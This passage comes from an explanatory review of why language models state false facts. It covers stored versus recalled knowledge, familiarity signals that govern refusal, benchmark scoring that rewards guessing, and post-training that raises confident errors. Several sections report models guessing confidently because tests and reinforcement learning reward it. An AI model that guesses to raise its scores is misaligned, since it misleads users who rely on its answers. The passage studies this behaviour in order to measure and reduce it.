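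The nearest support for the idea concerns a different part of the network. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught a model with 3 billion weights the five-digit codes for 1,600 invented identifiers. The model then confidently made up codes for identifiers it had never seen, although it had declined to answer such questions before this training. The hidden vectors for these unseen identifiers could still be distinguished, because they lay further from those of the learned facts. Liang and colleagues conclude that the information is lost in the final step that turns the hidden vector into scores, but they do not single out normalisation as the cause.

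## Is a wrong answer a missing fact, a failed recall or a failure to notice ignorance?

A model can fail to recall a stored fact even when fine-tuning has not disturbed it. If a model wrongly answers that Ilse Marran was born in Oslo, its weights may lack the right answer, or they may contain it but the question doesn't trigger its recall. In both cases the model could have abstained, so it has also failed to detect that it couldn't produce the right answer.

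These three failures look the same to the person who asked, but they need different remedies. A larger model or more training text can supply missing facts, but may do little for facts the model has stored and can't retrieve. A model that always abstained when it had no answer would invent very little, no matter how many facts it had failed to learn.

### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate missing facts from failed recall in 13 models, including commercial ones whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Its test, WikiProfile, uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. According to one article, the band Love and Money began with Bobby Paterson as its bassist. A direct question follows the article's order, giving the band and asking for the bassist. A reverse question gives the bassist and asks for the band.

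Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and answers too vague to judge don't count.

A fact is *encoded* if the grade is above one half on at least one of two tasks that recreate the original context. In one task, the model continues the article from just before the answer, in this case after the word "bassist". In the other, it reads the same text with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence. A fact is *known* if the grade is above one half on all four questions asked without the article. Two of these are direct and two are reverse, in different wordings.

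Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. They always tested encoding without it, to reduce the chance that a model would work out an answer it had not stored. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
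| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The strongest models tested, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall some of the facts they had encoded, amounting to roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, encoded only 92 percent of the facts.

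In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent, but recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. The larger model had stored many more facts, but it couldn't retrieve a good part of them when asked.

Gemini 3 Pro also encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them. It encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles and 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled only 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least-visited articles, compared with 85 percent from the most-visited. Thinking narrowed this gap, adding 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

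### How much the measure can support

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look large, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact but all four questions to count as knowing it. In 40 to 50 percent of the cases where the larger models failed to recall a fact without thinking, they failed only the reverse questions. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83 percent of its encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74 percent. If only the direct questions counted, it would fail to recall 17 percent of these facts, about half the rate under the full definition.

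A model that fails only the reverse question might have learned the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues argue that it has usually learned both, because models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four options. This is some evidence for their view, but a model can also find the right option by ruling out the other three.

The priming text may also inflate the results. It averages 116 words, and a model might combine it with other knowledge to infer an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that were hard to guess, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, provides a rough check. It was given the same texts and encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so the text alone rarely reveals the answer. A larger model, however, has more knowledge to combine with the text. The strongest models still encoded nearly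 all the facts when the passing grade was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, which rules out occasional lucky guesses but not inferences that a model makes every time.

The most important limit is that WikiProfile draws on Wikipedia. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in pretraining, so even a rarely visited article is a favourable case for finding stored facts. WikiProfile includes nobody like Pavel Dorn, who appears nowhere in the training data. The results therefore don't contradict the floor that Kalai and colleagues derived.

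These findings count against the broader claim that models invent answers mainly because they never learned the facts. Even with thinking, GPT-5 couldn't produce 16 percent of the WikiProfile facts, but it had encoded three-quarters of those. For the subjects an encyclopaedia covers, most of a strong model's errors therefore seem to be failures of recall, and training on more text would fix few of them. For obscure people and events, missing facts are probably still the main cause.

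### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Writing intermediate text helps with long calculations. It is more surprising that it also helps with a question about a birthplace, which has no intermediate steps to write down. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this effect in three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and drew up to 100 answers to each question.

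With thinking on, all three models were more likely to give at least one right answer, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled. The models therefore gave some right answers with thinking on that they almost never gave with it off. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although few questions in the set needed several steps.

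Thinking helps partly because it adds computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the work it can do before producing a token. Each token it generates before the answer adds another pass through those layers, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. To test whether the extra computation helps on its own, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

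The filler's length mattered, apart from any benefit of the model's thinking mode. In the same mode, a single "Let me think." did worse than the full-length filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,000 tokens, then less and less beyond that. No amount of filler matched real thinking over many attempts.

The content of the thinking must therefore matter too. Gekhman and colleagues call the second effect factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. They extracted the facts from each stretch of thinking and removed any that repeated the question or tied an answer to it. Then they turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length.

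In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off. When it could think first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off if the prompt listed the first nine kings, but when filler of the same length replaced that list, it named the seventh king. In terms of the associative memory, the related facts may supply parts of the key that the question leaves out.

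The experiment probably overstates the effect of priming somewhat. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, and the model might have copied it from there.

Priming also carries a risk, because the facts come from the same weights as the answer and may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in each stretch of thinking:

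| Facts recalled while thinking | Right answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still right less often, but the difference was much smaller. Even that comparison can't fully establish that the false facts caused the errors, because it relies on whatever thinking the model happened to produce.

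Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. This is awkward in practice because a checker with web search could usually look up the answer directly.

The WikiProfile results fit the view that thinking mainly helps recall. In models trained to think, thinking recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded, far below the rate for encoded facts. The training seems to matter, because when Calderon and colleagues only prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the three larger ones became more likely to produce a right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to produce it consistently.

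### When a name looks familiar

The WikiProfile grades leave out refusals, so they can't show whether a model could have detected that it had no answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this ability inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

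Ferrando and colleagues then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept. In the middle layers, the researchers found some that were active almost only for known entities and others active almost only for unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. For instance, the film title *12 Angry Men* activated a "known" direction, and the invented title *20 Angry Men* activated an "unknown" one.

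The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal vectors while it processed a question. In the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. When they altered the weights so that the network could no longer add this direction to its vectors, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, though in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

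The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, especially in the parts of the attention layers that retrieve facts about it. The signal therefore seems to influence recall as well as the decision to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the model before its chat training, so that training apparently adapted an existing signal to produce refusals.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a similar signal controls refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.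 When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

This mechanism can fail because the model may recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Suppose the training data contain many reviews of Ilse Marran's concerts but never mention where she was born. A question about her birthplace then activates the features for a known entity, which suppress the default refusal. Without a stored birthplace, the model may well name Vienna because many musicians come from there.

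Anthropic's researchers found a natural case of this. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less famous researcher, those features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

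If this account is right, failed recall may be particularly hard for a model to detect. Most WikiProfile facts concern subjects that must have appeared in the models' training data, so the models would tend to recognize the names whether or not the question leads them to recall the fact.

But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Anthropic estimates its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get a clear effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

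### The familiarity account in newer models

Two studies from July 2026 support the distinction between familiarity and knowledge, and also find that a model can contain a familiarity signal that never affects its answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple statistics computed from the network's activity just before the first word of the answer could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly.

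The measure was AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen famous name scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5, and all four models scored between 0.95 and 1. Obscure real names were as easy to tell from famous ones as invented names were, so the result doesn't depend on the invented names looking odd.

The smallest model already had this signal, but it got all five answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. The grading was harsh, since it also failed some answers that had been cut short. Under a more lenient standard, the smallest model succeeded for 6 athletes and the largest for 33. Recognising a name evidently takes a much smaller model than stating facts about the person. The four models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones. Only two of the 2,520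 answers were refusals, and one was hedged.

A follow-up, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), tested twelve models from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. In every family, a simple classifier could tell real Polish people and places from invented ones using the network's activity. For the largest models in each family, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so the signal probably partly reflects how plausible a name looks.

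Only Gemma 4 ever refused to answer. The largest models of the other three families each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented people and places, and never refused. Qwen3-14B answered every time even though it was right more than half the time about only 7 of 240 real people and places.

Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 while it answered questions about athletes:

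| Athletes | Refusals, unchanged | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" | Pushed towards "familiar" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | | 0% |

Pushing the model towards "familiar" made it fluently invent biographies. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. The experiment extends Ferrando and colleagues' steering result to a newer model, and the effect towards invention was much stronger than they usually saw. But it covered only one model and 42 athletes of each kind. Brzezinka also applied the change throughout the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal normally decides whether it refuses.

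Something besides familiarity also affects whether a model refuses. Gemma 4 refused 52 to 64 percent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to caution about biographies, which adds to the effect of the familiarity signal.

The signal is also a crude measure of how much a model knows. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, it distinguished real names from invented ones but hardly varied with how often people looked up the name's Wikipedia article, so it can't show whether the model lacks a particular fact about a real name. In the largest Polish model from the earlier study, however, the signal rose steadily with popularity.

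Other signals come closer to identifying wrong answers. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate direction that distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This direction was also active in text about undisclosed information. Disagreement among repeated answers did slightly better in the follow-up study, at 0.76 to 0.81 across four models, because a model without the fact often names a different city each time. This method requires several answers, and it misses an error that the model gives every time.

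These results suggest that many invented answers come from models that already contain some information about their own ignorance. Whether a model abstains depends largely on whether post-training has taught it to use that information.

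## Does training after pretraining reduce invention or add to it?

Post-training can reduce invention or add to it. OpenAI's researchers note that it makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the web. It can also teach them to decline a question about an unfamiliar name. But developers use post-training to raise test scores too, and most tests give no credit for declining, so it can teach models to guess.

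### Why most tests reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for Pavel Dorn's birthday, where p is 1/365.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 400 scores 600. The model that guesses scores about 640, so it ranks higher, but it also makes about 360 false statements.

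OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at grade answers only as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because a model that abstains would still score worse on all the other benchmarks than one that guesses. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

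The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing in real models it causes. A benchmark score affects a model only through its developers' choices. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing more directly, because each lucky guess makes similar guesses more likely.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

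p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for four answers:

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 44% | 0.44 | −0.12 | −1.24 | −4.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

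(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI's researchers want to state the threshold, t, and to use it in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, in which models repair software. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores better than a more cautious one when the penalty is small, but worse when it is large. If the threshold is stated, a model can adjust to it, so one model can be best at every setting. Testers can also vary t and check whether the model makes fewer errors as t rises.

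One objection is that the right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. The researchers accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for how serious an error is, and leaves out hedged answers and clarifying questions.

People also disagree about which tests should penalize errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, agrees that not penalizing errors encourages guessing on factual questions, but considers attempts that might fail useful in other work, such as coding. This seems right when a failed attempt is easy to detect, such as a program that won't run, but it is less convincing when the user can't check the result.

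The most serious difficulty is that the rule works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Under this rule, a model that is 95 percent confident in a false answer should give that answer even at t = 0.9.

Some rankings have begun to penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test's main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This is the rule above with t = 0.5. The firm also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on several benchmarks combined. In June 2026, the index gave 8 percent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4 percent to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current weights are 10 and 5 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

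Those weights are enough to discourage guessing on this test. If a model gets half the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, answering one more raises its combined score only if that answer has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. But another 10 percent of the same index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions on which only right answers count.

### Confidence before and after post-training

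*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion weights with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from two public sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence was at least 95 percent.

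The last two columns of the table divide the confident errors by all the answers given with at least 95 percent confidence:

| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, pretrained | Share of confident answers wrong, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
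| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because post-trained models are confident more often, including when they are right. The share of confident answers that are wrong is therefore a fairer comparison. In a calibrated model, that share should be no more than about 5 percent. The pretrained models stay within that limit and the post-trained ones far exceed it, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier measurements of GPT-4.

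The study's exact figures are uncertain because its tables are inconsistent. Post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every model in one table, but raises it in most of the same models in another. The post-trained Qwen3 8B makes 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. Confident errors increase after post-training in both, but it is unclear from the study whether the models became more or less accurate overall.

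Some of the overconfidence depends on the chat format, the markers that tell a model it is reading a user's message. When Huang and colleagues removed these markers, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B, and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The pretrained versions made 63, 92 and 18 such errors, respectively. The researchers conclude that post-training's changes to the weights cause most of the overconfidence, but removing the markers eliminated most of the increase in the Qwen and Llama models. The two causes are hard to separate because the markers have an effect only after post-training has taught the model to respond to them.

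To find out which stage was responsible, the researchers tested Tülu 3. Its developers built it from Llama 3.1 8B and released a copy after each stage. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after instruction fine-tuning, to 621 after training on preferred and rejected responses, and to 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6 to 25 percent of all questions.

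The method used for the preference stage, direct preference optimisation, has no natural stopping point. Its loss for one pair of responses is

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is a fixed number, and Δ measures how far training has increased the model's preference for the better response over the worse one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, however large Δ already is. If the two responses differ in a fact the model doesn't know, training still pushes it to be surer.

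Huang and colleagues capped βΔ, setting the cap lower when the starting model was less certain. They trained Mistral 7B on the same preference data for ten passes. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors and was 43.8 percent accurate without the cap, compared with 1,559 errors and 47.6 percent accuracy with it. After one pass, however, the cap prevented only 39 of 1,630 confident errors. It therefore seems to protect mainly against training for too long, and it doesn't teach the model to abstain.

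Overconfidence also makes errors harder to detect. When the researchers sampled repeated answers at random, the post-trained models gave the same false answer again for 68 percent of their confident errors. Disagreement between answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones, which is almost no better than chance. Brzezinka's figures for a similar method were much higher, so the result may depend heavily on the questions and models.

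### How a right answer can reinforce a false statement

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are often trained with reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model is asked where Ilse Marran was born. It writes in its reasoning that she was born in Oslo, then corrects itself and answers "Trieste". The correct answer earns a reward, and the training step makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement about Oslo.

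Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether such statements stay in the model. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions are about stories and articles, which the researchers first taught the models through further pretraining.

For each training question, the researchers picked an attempt that reached the right final answer and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, extract a false statement from its reasoning. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood and three other plausible options. For comparison, they did the same with false statements from the models' reasoning about questions outside the training data.

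The memorisation score of a false statement h is

m(h) = (average of a(h) over later checkpoints) − (a(h) just before the update)

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and a(h) is 1 if that copy chooses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the model did not choose Oslo just before the update but chose it at four of the next five checkpoints, the score would be 0.8, or 80 points.

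Falsehoods from rewarded attempts scored 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for those from questions outside the training data. All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions, with scores of 3.2 to 6.9 points for the rewarded falsehoods. The increase for any one falsehood is small, but a quarter to a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

Correcting the mistake made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the only set where models corrected themselves often enough to compare, scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by 0.08 points on average. This makes sense if training raises the probability of every token in a rewarded attempt, including the false sentence before a correction like "No, it was Trieste."

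Memorisation was generally stronger on harder questions. A likely reason is that the training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and gives each correct attempt more weight when fewer are correct. If a fraction q of the attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of √((1 − q)/q). With eight attempts, that is 2.65 if only one is correct and 0.38 if seven are. A falsehood in the only correct attempt is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly as a falsehood in one of seven correct attempts.

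The models also became less likely to abstain. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average after the reward. A second pass through the training data did not generally erase the falsehoods. On QuALITY, a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model lowered the memorisation score by only about half a point.

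A multiple-choice test can't show how often a model would state these falsehoods unprompted. The options also left out the truth, so the test doesn't show that a model would choose the falsehood over the truth. As a partial check, the researchers measured how likely the model was to generate each falsehood when given the question. This probability rose sharply after the rewarded update, with no comparable rise for the other falsehoods.

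Another weakness of the comparison is that the unrewarded falsehoods came from questions the models never trained on, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the same subject. Falsehoods from failed attempts at the training questions would have been a closer match.

The training improved the models' final answers even though it strengthened some of their false beliefs. After two passes, accuracy on new questions had risen by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY.

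### How often strong models guess

AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. The hallucination rate it reports has a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere here:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't produce the right answer, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of the model's answers are false.

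The rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

To see what the rates mean, suppose each model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

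| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 600 | 236 | 164 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 600 | 44 | 356 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 600 | 16 | 384 | 97% |

All four would score 60 percent on an ordinary accuracy test, although the first would make about fifteen times as many false statements as the last.

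A model can have a low rate of invention without knowing much, since declining every question would give it a rate of zero. On one of its leaderboards, Artificial Analysis lists a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

These figures also can't show how much of the difference comes from post-training, because the models differ in their pretraining too. But they show that a language model can be strong without guessing often.

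### The price in right answers

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some right answers when it abstains, because some of its guesses would have been correct. Suppose it is 95 percent confident about 500 questions, 60 percent about 300 and 10 percent about 200:

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 675 | 325 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 655 | 145 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 475 | 25 | 500 |

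The first step avoids 180 errors and loses only 20 right answers. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids another 120 errors but loses 180 right answers.

The trade-off between fewer errors and fewer correct answers can be much worse if the model's confidence is unreliable. Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. Confident errors fell only from 324 to 306, and the model kept just 65 percent of the correct answers it had previously given with high confidence.

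Training can teach abstention more directly. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown facts. It made far fewer errors, but it answered only about 37 percent of all test questions correctly.

Results from recent commercial models suggest that a model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for the comparison model, and was slightly more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Gemini's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations, so a developer can now improve its ranking by reducing them.

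The two Gemini models show how hard it is to set the right level of caution. Argon answered about 48 percent of the questions correctly and Carbon 58 percent. Their hallucination rates imply that Argon answered about 2 percent of all questions wrongly and Carbon about 5 percent, so Carbon gained about four right answers for every extra wrong one. Carbon may have stored more facts, or Argon may have declined many questions that it could have answered.

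Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the scale that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and its hallucination rate was 50 percent. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65 percent of the questions right and 17 percent wrong. It therefore beats Carbon on ordinary accuracy, but Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 of a point.

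## Where does factual knowledge end and reasoning begin, and can tests tell them apart?

Penalizing wrong answers makes a model more careful about using the facts stored in its weights, but doesn't remove them. Some researchers would go further and build a model that stores few facts and looks up the rest. This would work only if the model could reason without the facts it doesn't store, so researchers would need to distinguish the facts a model learns from what it needs for reasoning.

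### A small model that looks things up

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls such a model a "cognitive core". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that pretraining does two "unrelated" things: the network picks up knowledge, and it forms circuits for general tasks such as learning from examples in a prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits. He thinks a good core might need only a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in leading models, because large models use most of their capacity to memorise low-quality web text.

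Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a similar ideal, "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every imaginable tool. According to Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* (2025), he added that OpenAI was not about to release one.

Separating reasoning from stored knowledge could make models cheaper to run. As Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, a model used to find the most important email in an inbox also has to compute with weights that store the order of the kings of England. Many large models now reduce this waste by using only some of their weights for each token. A reasoning core small enough for a phone could run all day for almost nothing.

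Karpathy also thinks memory gets in the way of reasoning. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for general patterns, while models can fall back on what they remember. When Karpathy was writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, coding models kept trying to add a standard component for synchronising eight processors, although the program already did this in its own way. The models followed a habit instead of the text in the prompt. Removing the knowledge behind the habit might help, but so might training the model to read more carefully.

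Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that the most useful models will ever contain almost no factual knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples and apply them more widely only after much practice. In a network, too, removing the examples may remove the technique. Good reasoning may also need broad concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and small models seem to have fewer of these. Karpathy partly agrees. He says a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason on its own, so a core would keep some basic knowledge and lose only obscure facts.

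A core would also have to recognise when to look something up, and having few facts doesn't guarantee that. The smallest Polish model Brzezinka tested had little knowledge of famous athletes but still almost never declined to answer.

In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) built two models along these lines, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and trained them on about 3.25 million synthetic questions, nearly all answerable from passages in the prompt. In one example, the passage falsely states that Charles de Gaulle became the first president of the United States in 2022. Asked who the first president was, the larger model answers "Charles de Gaulle", as intended. The smaller model scored 9.5 points higher than a general model 2.8 times its size on a test of whether answers follow the supplied text.

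However, both models started as ordinary pretrained Qwen3 models, so they still have stored facts and have only learned to set them aside. Savkin and colleagues also want them to use everyday knowledge to fill gaps in the passages. And as the de Gaulle example shows, a model that always follows its passages will repeat any errors in them.

### From a birthday to a method of proof

How much knowledge could be removed from a core depends on what counts as a fact. A birthday such as Pavel Dorn's is the clearest example of a removable fact because it is arbitrary, almost nothing else depends on it, and one line in the prompt fully replaces it.

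The meaning of a word is just as arbitrary. Nothing about the letters of "port" indicates a town with a harbour, yet a model needs that meaning to infer that somebody born in a port was born by the sea. It can look up a few words in a dictionary, but not all of them, because it has to know many words already to read the definitions.

A model can know the times table as a set of facts or as a skill. It may have stored 7 × 8 = 56 as one of a hundred separate facts, or it may work out the answer by adding, and its answer looks the same in both cases. A harder problem, such as 7,348 × 8,216, can show that a model has a general method, but a model that knows the method could still fail if it had lost the times table, which long multiplication usually uses at every step.

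A model can look up a theorem, and a good enough reasoner could derive it. The difficulty is recognising when to use it. Suppose a model has to work out how high a five-metre ladder reaches if its foot is three metres from the wall. The answer is four metres, by Pythagoras' theorem, but the question doesn't mention Pythagoras or even a triangle. A model that hadn't stored the theorem would first have to work out that there was something to look up.

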